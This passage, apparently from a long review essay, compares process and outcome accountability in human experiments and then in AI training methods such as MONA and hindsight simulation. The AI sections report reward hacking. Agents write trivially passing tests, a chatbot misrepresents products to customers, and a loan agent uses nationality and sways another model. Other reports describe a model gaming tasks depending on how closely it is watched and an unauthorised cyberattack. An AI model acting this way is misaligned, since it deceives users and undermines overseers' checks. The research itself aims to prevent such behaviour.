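The idea that agents choose what they can defend is also too flexible at present, because almost any result would fit it if researchers decided afterwards which choice had been defensible. To test it properly, researchers would first have to establish what the audience accepts and then predict how agents will choose. The recommendations in Hannover come closest to this, since agents learned from them in advance what the principal wanted.

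### Thinking before and after committing to a view

In a 1999 review of research on accountability, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability improves thinking only under certain conditions. People have to know before they form a view that they will be accountable, and they must not know what their audience thinks. The audience should also care more about how people decide than about what they decide. Tetlock told Government Executive in 2017 that people also need to respect the audience, and that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

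In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) tested how much early thinking and not knowing the audience's views matter. They asked 325 people for their opinions on four disputed policies, including the death penalty and a nuclear weapons freeze. Some answered anonymously. The others expected to defend their opinions in a recorded conversation with another participant, whose views were liberal, conservative or unknown.

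Half the participants wrote down their thoughts before giving their opinions, and half did so afterwards. The researchers scored these thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. Participants scored 1 for a one-sided argument and 3 for recognising competing considerations. The last column gives the opinions of those who wrote their thoughts first, on a scale where 7 is the most liberal.

| Expected audience | Complexity: thoughts written first | Complexity: opinions given first | Opinions: thoughts written first |
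|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 |
| Unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 |

Participants who thought first and did not know their audience's views gave the most complex thoughts. Tetlock and colleagues believe these participants were trying to anticipate objections from every side. But their average score of 2.05 was only about halfway between a one-sided argument and one that recognised competing considerations. The questions had no correct answers, so the experiment could not show whether more complex thinking led to better decisions.

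People who knew the audience's views shifted their own opinions toward those views if they thought before answering, but did not shift significantly if they answered straight away. This conformity therefore seems to have required some thought about the audience's position, although Tetlock and colleagues had expected it to be almost automatic.

Accountability had the opposite effect on people who had already given their opinions. They wrote simpler thoughts than unaccountable people did, apparently because they were looking for reasons why they had been right. They had known about the conversation before they gave their opinions, so early notice was not enough to prevent this rationalisation. People also needed to think the issue through before committing themselves.

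Rationalising an earlier decision can lead people to take more risk in the next one. Tetlock and colleagues cite an experiment by Fox and Staw (1979), in which decision-makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board. Stopping would have meant admitting a mistake to the people judging them.

Conformity can help an agent follow its principal's preferences. The Lyon managers had a fairly clear idea of what their shareholders wanted, so they did not meet the condition that the audience's views be unknown, but they still made better choices for shareholders. Conformity becomes harmful when the audience is mistaken about the facts, or when the agent answers to someone other than the principal.

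Professionals may face this problem more often than students in a laboratory. *Do the Right Thing* (1999) describes a simulated meeting about advertising copy in which staff from several advertising agencies took part. Accountability did not always make them emphasise the most accurate information, and could lead them to emphasise what was acceptable to the people they answered to. Agency staff work for people whose views they know well, whereas many laboratory participants expect questions from a stranger.

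Patil and colleagues argue that this difference makes process accountability look better in the laboratory than it may be at work. Most experimenters do not tell participants which procedures the evaluator approves of, so participants look for reasoning that anyone would accept. Organisations usually have approved procedures, and an employee can satisfy an evaluator by following them even when they are flawed.

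The way an evaluator asks for an explanation may matter too. Patil and colleagues note that changing a few words can turn a polite request into a demand. In the 1989 experiment, accountable participants were more nervous than unaccountable ones (4.30 against 3.11 on a seven-point scale), which supports Lukas and colleagues' assumption that explaining is unpleasant. But they also had more fun (3.93 against 3.15). Patil and colleagues suggest that interviewing people about their reasoning can signal that the researchers value their contribution. If so, some of the benefits found in laboratories may come from this sign of respect, and an interrogation about the same decision might not produce them.

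## When answering for results produces better decisions

An organisation can ignore its agents' explanations and judge only their results. In a ten-month forecasting experiment, people who answered for their results did better than those who answered for their process. Process accountability has usually led to better judgements in the laboratory, which is why many psychologists advise against judging only results, but its advantage depends on the task.

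### The case for judging the process

Outcome accountability puts pressure on agents without showing them how to improve. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) compared it to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter. *What I do or how I do it* (2021) describes one of their experiments, in which participants chose jurors for a fictional court case. Participants who expected to justify their process made more use of the information about the candidates. Their choices were also more accurate when that information was relevant to the case, but not when it was irrelevant.

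Another argument concerns sunk costs, which can't be recovered. Suppose a company has spent €8 million on a product that needs another €3 million to finish and will then bring in only €2 million. Finishing it would lose a further €1 million, so the company should stop, however much it has already spent. *Accountability and Close-Call Counterfactuals* (Markman and Tetlock, 2000) describes a 1992 study by Simonson and Staw in which outcome accountability made people more committed to a losing course of action, while process accountability made them less committed.

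Simonson and Staw propose that people who answer for results feel a stronger need to defend their earlier mistakes. A manager who answers for the process can admit that a product has failed and still get a good evaluation if the reasoning was sound.

Guidance on how decisions affect performance may provide some of the same benefit. RSM, the business school of Erasmus University Rotterdam, describes an experiment in which 83 students played managers of a clothing retailer. After a one-year trial of longer opening hours, they decided how much to invest in the project. Students who were accountable for their decision process made better decisions. Showing students a chain of causes leading from decisions to performance also helped, even when the real effects were more complicated than the chain suggested.

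In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) object that most experiments on process and outcome accountability lasted a single session, involved little chance and used problems whose answers the experimenters already knew. In such tasks, a careful method usually leads to a good answer, and participants have little time to learn from their results.

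### When the evidence does not simply add up

Even in short experiments, the advantage of process accountability depends on the type of problem. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people predicted an outcome from several pieces of information, or cues. In an elemental task, each cue adds a fixed amount to the outcome, while in a configural task, the effect of one cue depends on another.

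For example, suppose a doctor has to predict how far two drugs will lower a patient's blood pressure.

| Drugs taken | Fall in blood pressure if the effects add up | Fall in blood pressure if the drugs interfere with each other |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 10 | 10 |
| B only | 15 | 15 |
| A and B | 25 | 5 |

A doctor who works out each drug's effect and adds the two will predict a fall of 25 for a patient who takes both. This prediction is correct in the middle column but wrong by 20 points in the last. A doctor who remembers an earlier patient on both drugs will be right in either case.

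De Langhe and colleagues found that process accountability led to better judgements than outcome accountability in elemental tasks, but not in configural ones. They conclude that process accountability helps people work out how much each cue matters, but doesn't improve their use of remembered cases. Some later work overstates this result. The 2014 review by Patil and colleagues reports that outcome accountability improved performance in configural tasks, but de Langhe and colleagues claim only that process accountability had no advantage in those tasks.

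Even the benefit in elemental tasks may not be reliable. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, ran one experiment with an elemental task and one with a configural task, and asked participants to justify their judgements on randomly selected trials. They suspected that this would make people rely less on memory and more on rules, which should lower accuracy in the configural task and raise it in the elemental one. Having to justify their judgements changed neither people's accuracy nor their strategy in either task.

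### Ten months of forecasting

Chang and colleagues tested accountability in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence services. From August 2014 to June 2015, 1,850 people estimated the probabilities of political and economic events. The 137 questions included whether Russia would annex more Ukrainian territory before the end of 2014. Forecasters could update their estimates until each question closed.

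Everyone in the main experiment took a 90-minute course on good forecasting practices, such as checking how often similar events had happened before. Chang and colleagues then randomly assigned them to process accountability, outcome accountability or a hybrid that gave equal weight to both.

Forecasters under outcome accountability received a Brier score, which measures the squared distance between a forecast and what happened. If someone gives an event a 75% probability and it happens, the score is

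(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125

A score of zero is perfect, and someone who always answers 50% to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. Forecasters under process accountability received a process score instead. Half of it was based on habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating often and following links to news stories. The other half came from other trained forecasters, who rated their written reasoning.

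The table shows the accuracy of the average forecast in each group.

| Accountability | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.41 |
| Process | 0.33 |
| Hybrid | 0.30 |
| Outcome | 0.28 |

The gap between process and outcome accountability was 0.23 standard deviations. Someone who always gave the eventual answer a probability of about 63% would score 0.28, and someone who always gave it about 59% would score 0.33. Individual forecasters differed less than these group averages. Those under process accountability scored 0.018 worse than those under outcome accountability, and a different measure of accuracy showed no significant difference between individuals.

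The figure for unaccountable forecasters is less reliable, because Chang and colleagues recruited them separately and gave them no training. The lack of training may not have mattered much, since trained and untrained forecasters who answered for their results were about equally accurate (0.28 and 0.27).

Chang and colleagues had expected process accountability to help at first and outcome accountability to help later. Individuals in the two groups were about equally accurate on early questions, but those under outcome accountability were more accurate on later ones, which suggests that they learned more during the tournament. This is only indirect evidence that they coped better with change, because the experiment included no planned change in conditions. For more direct evidence, Chang and colleagues cite a flight-simulation experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in which outcome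 accountability made pilots better at improvising when conditions changed.

The groups also received different feedback. Forecasters under outcome accountability got accuracy scores about three times a month. Those under process accountability learned how events turned out but got no detailed breakdown of their accuracy until the season ended. The hybrid group received both types of score and was nearly as accurate as the outcome group, so frequent accuracy scores may have mattered more than the threat of being judged on them.

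Process accountability did worse, which is puzzling because forecasters who reported using the guidelines more often were more accurate in every group. Forecasters did not know exactly which habits counted toward their process scores, so deliberate gaming probably does not explain the result. Skilled forecasters may have been more inclined to use the guidelines, in which case pushing others to use them would help less than the correlation suggests. The guidelines may also have left out things that forecasters could learn only from their own results.

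Process accountability did make people more persuasive. When other forecasters read a written explanation, they changed their own forecast 10.6% of the time if the writer was accountable for process and 8.2% if the writer was accountable for outcomes. These changes usually improved accuracy, by about the same amount on average in both cases. The more persuasive explanations were therefore no more accurate a guide, which is a problem for anyone who wants to judge agents, human or AI, by how convincing their reasoning sounds.

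### Following the rules too closely or too loosely

In *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017) describe how people in changing conditions can err by sticking too closely to the rules or by straying too far from them. Chang and colleagues draw on this work to argue that people who answer for results are freer to experiment. Outcome accountability therefore carries a greater risk that people will stray too far, while process accountability carries a greater risk that they will follow approved procedures too closely.

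Suppose a rule gives the right answer 70% of the time. Someone who always follows it will be right 70% of the time. Someone who tries to beat the rule by overriding it in 30% of cases, without being able to tell which cases are exceptions, will be right only

(0.7 × 0.7) + (0.3 × 0.3) = 58%

of the time. Now suppose conditions change and the rule is right only 40% of the time. The person who always follows it drops to 40%, while the person who overrides it gets (0.7 × 0.4) + (0.3 × 0.6) = 46%. That person also has a chance to notice that the exceptions now outnumber the cases that fit the rule.

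Patil and colleagues report that in an experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986), participants who were accountable for their accuracy relied less on a rule the experimenters had given them and looked for something better. Patil and colleagues see this as a sign that outcome accountability encourages new ideas. But in a task where chance limits accuracy, looking for something better may just mean giving up a good rule.

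Agents can also improve their measured results without doing better work. In a study that Patil and colleagues summarise, managers read that teachers had responded to outcome accountability by secretly adjusting test scores. Liberal managers tended to blame the system and wanted to switch to process accountability, while conservatives wanted stricter outcome accountability. When the story was about corporate personnel managers manipulating figures on minority advancement, the two groups swapped positions. So people's preferred kind of accountability may depend more on whom they distrust than on evidence about what works.

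### What people learn from a near miss

Agents who answer for results need to learn the right lessons from them. Markman and Tetlock asked 51 students to choose between two companies in each of four imaginary investments. Some students expected an interview about their performance, some expected to justify how they had made their decisions, and the rest were anonymous.

The chosen stock always finished the year at $50. The computer varied the price of the other stock, so each student had one clear win, one clear loss, one narrow win and one narrow loss. After each result, students imagined dividing $1,000 between the same two companies. The table shows how much they put into the stock they originally chose.

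| Final price of the other stock | Not accountable | Outcome accountability | Process accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 (clear loss) | $303 | $209 | $349 |
| $50.50 (narrow loss) | $365 | $278 | $476 |
| $49.50 (narrow win) | $782 | $793 | $523 |
| $20 (clear win) | $849 | $883 | $874 |

Students under outcome accountability invested $515 more after a narrow win than after a narrow loss, even though the other stock's final price differed by only one dollar between the two cases. For students under process accountability, the difference was $48. Markman and Tetlock suggest that the process-accountable students paid more attention to what had nearly happened, so a narrow win worried them and a narrow loss encouraged them.

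A difference of one dollar is weak evidence of which company is the better investment, so the students under process accountability seem to have drawn the more sensible conclusion. The others judged their own decisions much as biased evaluators judge an agent's. However, the stock that narrowly lost had been gaining on the one that narrowly won, so some students may have been following a trend. Students under process accountability also still invested far more after a clear win than after a clear loss. Each group had only 17 students, and none of the money was real.

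### Trying something new

An agent must sometimes choose between sticking with a method that already works (exploitation) and trying others that might work better (exploration). *What I do or how I do it* reports an experiment on this choice in which business students ran a virtual lemonade stand for 20 rounds. They could change the location, price, colour and recipe. A letter from the previous manager described settings that earned about 90 units of play money, but this manager had never tried another location.

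Each student expected to have to justify their profits, their strategy, both or neither. In any given round, expecting to justify profits (outcome accountability) made students 1.48 times as likely to stop exploring for good, while expecting to justify strategy (process accountability) made them 0.61 times as likely. These figures measure how long students explored and don't show how much they earned.

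The analysis also left out 16 of the 227 students, 15 of them in the outcome condition, because their answers suggested they had misunderstood what they would have to justify. Removing people after they have read different instructions can make the groups less comparable, so the effect of outcome accountability is less certain than that of process accountability.

Two surveys, of 361 and 438 employees, support the finding for process accountability. In both, employees who felt more accountable for their process reported more exploration. Outcome accountability was not significantly associated with exploration in either survey, but it was associated with more exploitation in the larger one. In a separate product-design task with 147 participants, *Effects of process and outcome accountability on idea generation* found that outcome accountability reduced the number of ideas.

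These results seem to contradict the tournament, where outcome accountability apparently helped people learn, and they conflict with the idea that process accountability leads to conformity. One explanation is that agents stick with whatever they already know to be acceptable. The lemonade sellers had no approved way of thinking, but they knew a strategy that made a respectable profit, so those who had to justify their results could safely repeat it. The forecasters had approved guidelines to follow, but no safe result to repeat because every question was new.

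How an organisation treats mistakes may also matter. Schedlinsky (2025), in *The effect of process monitoring on beyond-the-job process improvements*, finds that when a firm has no policy of avoiding errors, monitoring employees' processes motivates them to improve those processes. They do so to impress management.

Results were mixed on whether combining process and outcome accountability increases exploration. In the smaller survey, process accountability was associated with more exploration only when outcome accountability was at least moderate. The larger survey did not show this pattern. In the lemonade experiment, students who had to justify both profits and strategy explored in more rounds than those who had to justify only profits, but the test for an effect specific to the combination was not quite significant (p = .07).

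### Matching accountability to the task

Process accountability may suit simple tasks, and outcome accountability complex ones. *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici, 2022) pooled nine experiments, including the forecasting tournament, and found no significant difference between the two overall. Outcome accountability did better by 0.48 standard deviations in six complex tasks, and process accountability did better by 0.96 in three simple ones.

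But results varied widely even among tasks of similar complexity. The sample sizes listed for the nine experiments add up to 1,362, not the stated total of 1,080. One experiment has the same group sizes as the tournament, which may be a copying error.

A later study by some of the same researchers found the opposite pattern. *Understanding missed nursing care through felt accountability focus and task complexity* (Suliman, Drach-Zahavy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 105 hospital nurses after three shifts each. Nurses who felt more accountable for their process reported missing less care when tasks were complex, while those who felt more accountable for outcomes reported missing less when tasks were simple. The effects were small, and the nurses rated everything themselves, so the survey can't show that accountability caused the difference.

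Complexity may be too broad a category. A nurse's task can have many steps and still have a well-tested procedure, while a short forecasting question may have none. A more useful question is probably whether anyone knows a good procedure in advance. Process accountability makes sense when someone does and following the procedure usually leads to a good result. Chang and colleagues point out that these are also the easiest tasks to hand over to an algorithm. When the best procedure is unknown or keeps changing, agents need to learn from results, and process accountability can keep them using an inadequate method.

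Results are useful only if they reflect more than luck. Suppose one agent's decisions succeed 60% of the time and another's succeed 50% of the time. If each makes one decision, the better agent will have the better result only 30% of the time, the worse agent will have it 20% of the time, and they will tie the other 50%. After 100 decisions each, the better agent will be ahead about 91% of the time. When results are noisy, outcome accountability can therefore identify good agents only after many similar decisions.

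The forecasters could answer more than a hundred questions, while the agents in Tilburg made only five investments. The agents also knew the odds from the start, so they could learn nothing from their wins and losses about how to invest.

Results must also arrive in time to influence later decisions. Forecasters could use each accuracy score to improve their forecasts on questions that were still open. The Dutch bank rescue was a single decision, and its final cost is still unknown 18 years later. An evaluator who wanted to improve the next rescue would therefore have had to judge how the minister decided. Chang and colleagues doubt whether their findings would hold where people have fewer chances to learn from feedback.

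Many jobs have some reliable procedures and some informative results, which is a reason to combine process and outcome accountability. The tournament's hybrid group was almost as accurate as the outcome group and almost as persuasive as the process group, but Chang and colleagues tested only an equal weighting of the two. Patil and colleagues describe another combination from finance, in which investment managers are rewarded for higher returns but must stay within risk limits. The limits apply to the decision itself, so an evaluator can check compliance before knowing whether the investment has paid off.

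## Training AI systems on approval or on results

Developers of AI systems also have to decide whether to judge an agent's decisions or their results. Many of them use reinforcement learning, in which the agent, here an AI system, tries an action and a person or program scores it with a number called a reward. The training procedure then adjusts the agent to make well-rewarded actions more likely, and the process repeats many thousands of times. Most tasks take several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each step with later rewards as well as its own, which is how a chess program learns to sacrifice a piece and win ten moves later.

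Rewarding an AI system's action for how good it looks beforehand resembles ex-ante accountability, while rewarding it for its results is closer to ex-post accountability. Developers also distinguish process supervision, which scores individual steps, from outcome supervision, which scores only the final result.

The comparison with people is limited because the Tilburg agents had to guess what their principals would reward, whereas training changes an AI system whether or not it predicts what will be rewarded. But some systems do seem to adapt to whoever is grading them. The Alignment Forum post *why do models task game* examines models that score well on a task without doing what the user wanted. Whether DeepSeek v4 Pro did this depended on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability and credit for partial success.

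### Why good scores can mislead

This behaviour is a form of reward hacking. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) use that term in *MONA* for cases where an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want if they understood it. Some hacks take one step, such as when a chatbot may tell users what they want to hear because they rate such answers highly. Others take several steps, none of which would be enough alone. For example, an agent might interfere with how its work will be measured and then do bad work that scores well.

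Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing the bad behaviour and changing the reward, which works only if they can recognise the behaviour as bad. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players took for a blunder and recognised as brilliant only after the game. The rules of Go define winning perfectly, so a strange move that wins must be good. But when the reward is an imperfect measure of what people want, a strange plan with a high reward may be brilliant or may exploit a flaw in the measure, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

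### Rewarding approval instead of results

Farquhar and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose a training method that stops an agent from learning multi-step hacks even if nobody can detect them. Its full name is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, where "myopic" means short-sighted. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise the expected value of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

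Here r₁ is the reward for the current step and r₂ and r₃ are the rewards for the next two. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. MONA drops every term after the first and adds a forecast in their place:

r = immediate reward + overseer's forecast of usefulness

The overseer, a person or another AI system, estimates how much an action will help with the rest of the task. The training procedure adds this estimate to the action's immediate reward and optimises the sum one step at a time. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer expects to be useful. An action that secretly prepares a later hack earns nothing extra, because the training procedure doesn't credit the later reward to it.

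In theory, an agent trained this way can still be capable. If the overseer's forecasts were perfect, MONA would find the best possible way to do the task. If the forecasts matched how well a human expert would do from each point onward, the agent would do at least as well as the expert, because it would always take the step that would be best if the expert then took over.

### An agent that writes its own tests

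In their main experiment, Farquhar and colleagues trained the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash to solve short programming problems in two steps. The agent first wrote ten tests, each with an input and the expected output. It then wrote a program, and most of its reward depended on the share of those tests that the program passed. A separate, fixed copy of the same model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how well they covered the problem.

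This gave the agent a way to cheat. One problem is to write a program that decides whether a triangle is isosceles, meaning that it has at least two equal sides. If all ten tests use isosceles triangles, every test is correct, but a program that always answers "true" passes them all.

The rewards show why ordinary training favours such tests. The score for the tests counted a tenth as much as the score for the program. Suppose that broad tests and simple tests both earn full marks for correctness, and that the agent's program passes 70% of the broad tests and 100% of the simple ones. Leaving out smaller adjustments, the agent's total rewards are

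broad tests: (0.1 × 1) + 0.7 = 0.8

simple tests: (0.1 × 1) + 1.0 = 1.1

Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore makes simple tests more likely. Under MONA, the test-writing step earns 0.1 whether the tests are simple or broad, so training does not push the agent toward either kind.

A penalty for long programs probably made cheating more attractive. Farquhar and colleagues call the penalty small, but it subtracted between 0.2 and 1.0 for a typical program, while passing every test earned only 1.0. A program that always answers "true" is very short, so an agent with simple tests could also incur a smaller penalty.

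The dataset had 1,149 problems, 649 for training and 500 for evaluation. Each problem came with 10 to 20 good tests that the agent never saw. Farquhar and colleagues trained ten agents with each method and gave both groups the same scores. The only difference was whether the reward for the program also affected how the agent learned to write tests.

The agents with ordinary training learned to write correct but overly simple tests, and then programs that did not solve the full problem. They earned high measured rewards but did badly on the hidden tests, where the MONA agents did better despite lower measured rewards. The MONA agents had tried the same hack during training, but it did not earn enough reward at either step for them to learn it.

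Gemini was already good at such problems, so to leave room for improvement, the researchers told it that it was "a bad programmer" who should write an incorrect solution. They report that agents with ordinary training also learned the hack without this instruction, so the instruction did not cause the cheating. But the MONA agents learned nothing new without it, so the evidence that MONA improves an agent's work comes from an agent that had been told to do badly.

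Ordinary training also led to multi-step reward hacking in a loan-decision task and a simple grid world, and MONA prevented it in both.

These results show a weakness of process supervision. The agents with ordinary training also received a score for their first step, so they were accountable for both process and outcome, much like the hybrid group in the forecasting tournament. But the forecasters could not influence the events that decided their scores, while the programming agents wrote the tests that measured their own work. If the final reward still reinforces earlier steps, an agent can learn a process that looks acceptable but produces a misleading result.

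### Approval must not come from the results

An overseer might try to improve the forecasts by finding out what happens next. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan-decision task, where the agent summarised an application and then decided on it from the summary alone. The agent was not supposed to consider the applicant's nationality, although doing so would have raised its score.

For the new test, the researchers gave each summary to a frozen model, which did not learn during training, and let it make the decision. They used the quality of that decision as the approval for the summary. The agent could no longer use the summary to influence its own later decision, but it soon learned to influence the frozen model's decision. The decisions changed when the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, which showed that the hack had returned. The hack did not return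 when another model judged the summary without seeing any decision.

Approval can depend on results to different degrees. Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of producing approval, roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer decides what to approve | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predict whether the action would help the overseer finish the task | The agent can follow only plans that the overseer could carry out |
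| Predict how useful the action will be if the agent continues | The agent may learn to make actions look more useful than they are |
| Ask a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may predict a high score without mentioning that it comes from a hack |
| Finish the task in a simulator and see what happens | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| Let the agent finish the task in a simulator | The agent can learn any hack that works in the simulator |
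| Let the agent finish the task in reality and use its score | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases, since people can often judge a plan that they couldn't have devised or carried out. Their main experiments used a crude form of this kind of approval. They scored tests for correctness, and nobody forecast how useful the tests would be. MONA's success with such limited approval is encouraging, but the experiment provides little evidence about how well people would forecast the value of steps in a long and unfamiliar task.

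### What MONA gives up

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that learns only what its overseer expects to work will miss good strategies that the overseer does not understand. MONA would probably not have found AlphaGo's surprising move. It will also, almost by definition, receive less measured reward than ordinary training, so a developer has to accept a lower score for a safety benefit that may be impossible to observe.

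MONA does not prevent single-step hacks. In the programming task, an agent could still write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Developers therefore have to choose steps small enough for an overseer to judge accurately, and nobody knows how small those steps would have to be for an agent far more capable than its overseer. The agent also still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step. MONA removes the reward for multi-step hacks, but an agent might still stumble on one or pursue one because of goals it acquired in some other way.

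In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the day, because those systems could do only limited damage and developers could usually spot and correct their hacks. That reasoning is weaker now. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) starts from an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which an AI model carried out an unauthorised cyberattack.

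### Letting evaluators see the consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) take the opposite approach in *RLHS*, which also appeared in January 2025. They argue that evaluators in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) make mistakes because they judge too early. In RLHF, people rate or compare a model's answers, and the model learns to produce answers that they prefer. Evaluators usually give these ratings at the end of a conversation, before anyone has acted on the advice, so they have to predict whether it will help. The model's own words can influence that prediction.

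Liang and colleagues call the benefit that a person expects after the conversation its foresight value. The hindsight value is the benefit that a separate model of the world predicts from the person's decision. Suppose a shopper wants a television with 8K resolution. Buying a suitable one is worth 0.8, buying an unsuitable one is worth −1 and buying nothing is worth 0. A certain television has only a 20% chance of being suitable, but a chatbot praises it so confidently that the shopper puts the chance at 95%. The two values of buying it are

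foresight: (0.95 × 0.8) − (0.05 × 1) = 0.71

hindsight: (0.20 × 0.8) − (0.80 × 1) = −0.64

If the chatbot were honest, the shopper would buy nothing, which is worth 0. The misleading answer therefore earns more reward than the honest one under foresight value, but less under hindsight value.

Liang and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, applies this idea without requiring people to act on bad advice. After each conversation, a language model simulates what the user would decide and what would follow, and the evaluator sees the result before giving a rating. The simulation may be wrong, but the chatbot's answer does not influence the facts the simulation reveals, so the chatbot gains nothing by making them sound better than they are.

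Liang and colleagues tested the method with chatbots that gave advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping test, each customer had a requirement and a choice of three products whose features only the chatbot could see. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $500 when a suitable product was available for $400 scored 0.8. They call this score true utility.

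A larger language model stood in for the human evaluators during training. When it gave feedback immediately, the chatbot's satisfaction ratings rose during training while true utility fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to claim that products met requirements when they did not. When the larger model was shown simulated consequences before giving feedback, satisfaction and true utility rose together.

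Liang and colleagues then asked 200 people to use the trained shopping chatbots, half using each kind. Participants asked about products, decided whether to buy one and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The share of returns is the regret rate.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
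|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before learning the result, people rated the two chatbots practically equally, so they could not tell which one was misleading them. After they learned the result, the ratings differed by about 0.8 standard deviations. People's first ratings were correlated with true utility for the chatbot trained on hindsight, but not for the other chatbot.

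Early judgement worked badly here because the shoppers saw only what the chatbot told them, whereas principals in Tilburg could see the agent's choice for themselves. The result was evidence of whether the chatbot had been honest. Hindsight can still mislead when chance plays a larger part, because evaluators are prone to outcome bias. In some of the simulated cases, the chatbot had no information on whether a product had the required feature. If it disclosed this and a shopper bought the product anyway, a bad result would be no reason to rate the chatbot lower.

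The benefits also extended beyond shopping. The model trained on hindsight feedback in the shop averaged 0.50 on a set of tests for false or invented statements, compared with 0.44 for the original model and 0.43 for the model trained on immediate feedback.

### Why the two methods disagree

Farquhar and colleagues want to keep results out of the reward, while Liang and colleagues want evaluators to see them. Each method removes a weakness in the other. An agent rewarded on an overseer's forecast can sway that forecast with its own words, as the shopping chatbot did. Rewarding results instead allows an agent to gain by tampering with how they are measured, as the programming agent did, or by luck.

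Luck is probably a smaller problem in training than hacks are. Liang and colleagues trained each kind of chatbot on 10,000 comparisons, and good and bad luck tend to cancel out over that many cases. But hacks build up during training, because an action becomes more common every time it earns a high reward.

In reply to Liang and colleagues, Farquhar and colleagues accept that hindsight can reduce flattery, which is a single-step hack, but note that feedback based on results brought multi-step hacking back in their own loan-decision task. For future systems far more capable than people, they think it is safer to rely on forecasts and to deal with flattery by other means, such as tools that help overseers judge work they could not judge alone.

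Liang and colleagues do not discuss MONA, but their method contains part of an answer. Its results come from a simulation, and nothing the chatbot tells the user can change whether a simulated television has 8K resolution. This protection depends on the chatbot only giving advice. If an agent acts for itself over many steps, the simulator must also model its actions, and the agent can learn to exploit any error in the simulator. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long, complicated chains of events would need a more flexible simulation.

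The disagreement therefore depends largely on what the agent can influence most easily. A chatbot that recommends products can corrupt a customer's first impression more easily than a later check on the product. For an agent that writes its own tests, the measured result is easier to corrupt. Neither team tried the other's method on its own task, and both used fairly small models that are now old. They also measured honesty and the quality of work, so their results do not show whether early or late judgement makes an AI system take more risk.

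### Combining forecasts with hindsight

Two papers from October 2026 use forecasts and results together, although in both the agent makes the forecast itself. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Hindsight*, begin with a gap in training on results. If two attempts both fail, they receive the same reward, even if the agent was confident in one and expected the other to fail. The researchers therefore ask the model to predict whether an attempt will succeed before it learns the result. Attempts for which the prediction was wrong then get more weight in training:

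weight = 1 + α × surprise

Surprise is 1 when the prediction was wrong and 0 when it was right, so with the standard setting of α = 1, a wrong prediction doubles an attempt's weight. The table shows results on science questions, including those for two variants that gave the extra weight to other attempts. The last column shows how often, at the end of training, the model failed when it had expected to succeed.

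| Attempts given extra weight | Average accuracy | Failures among predicted successes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0% | 34.2% |
| Random attempts | 65.4% | 33.3% |
| Failures only | 65.1% | 25.0% |
| Wrong predictions (α = 1) | 64.0% | 23.9% |

The method made the model less overconfident, but did not improve accuracy more than random weighting did. Giving extra weight to every failure also reduced overconfidence. The method's advantage was clearer on a set of tasks that required software tools, where failures among predicted successes fell from 40.7% to 33.6%, compared with 39.3% when only failures got extra weight.

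In *Self-Retrospection Distillation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use hindsight to train a model to predict what could go wrong in an attempt. The model makes a prediction before the attempt. A copy of the model that can see the finished attempt then makes the same kind of prediction, and training moves the first prediction closer to the second.

This helps when every attempt at a task fails. Many training methods compare an attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same task. If every attempt scores zero, none differs from the average and the model learns nothing, although the failures may show clearly what went wrong. In one test with a small model, every attempt failed in 98% of groups. The success rate was 0% after ordinary training and 60.6% when the lessons from hindsight were added. With a somewhat larger model, the average score on three mathematics tests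 rose from 46.2% to 56.3%.

Neither paper measures reward hacking, and neither method is designed to prevent it. If an agent succeeds by exploiting a faulty measure, it will record a success in hindsight and learn to forecast success.

A developer could instead use hindsight to improve the overseer, by recording its forecasts and later checking them against results. But an overseer trained to predict measured results might learn to approve of hacks that score well. Farquhar and colleagues raise the same objection to using a prediction market. The overseer would need results from an independent check, such as the hidden tests in the programming experiment.

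### Adding a monitor

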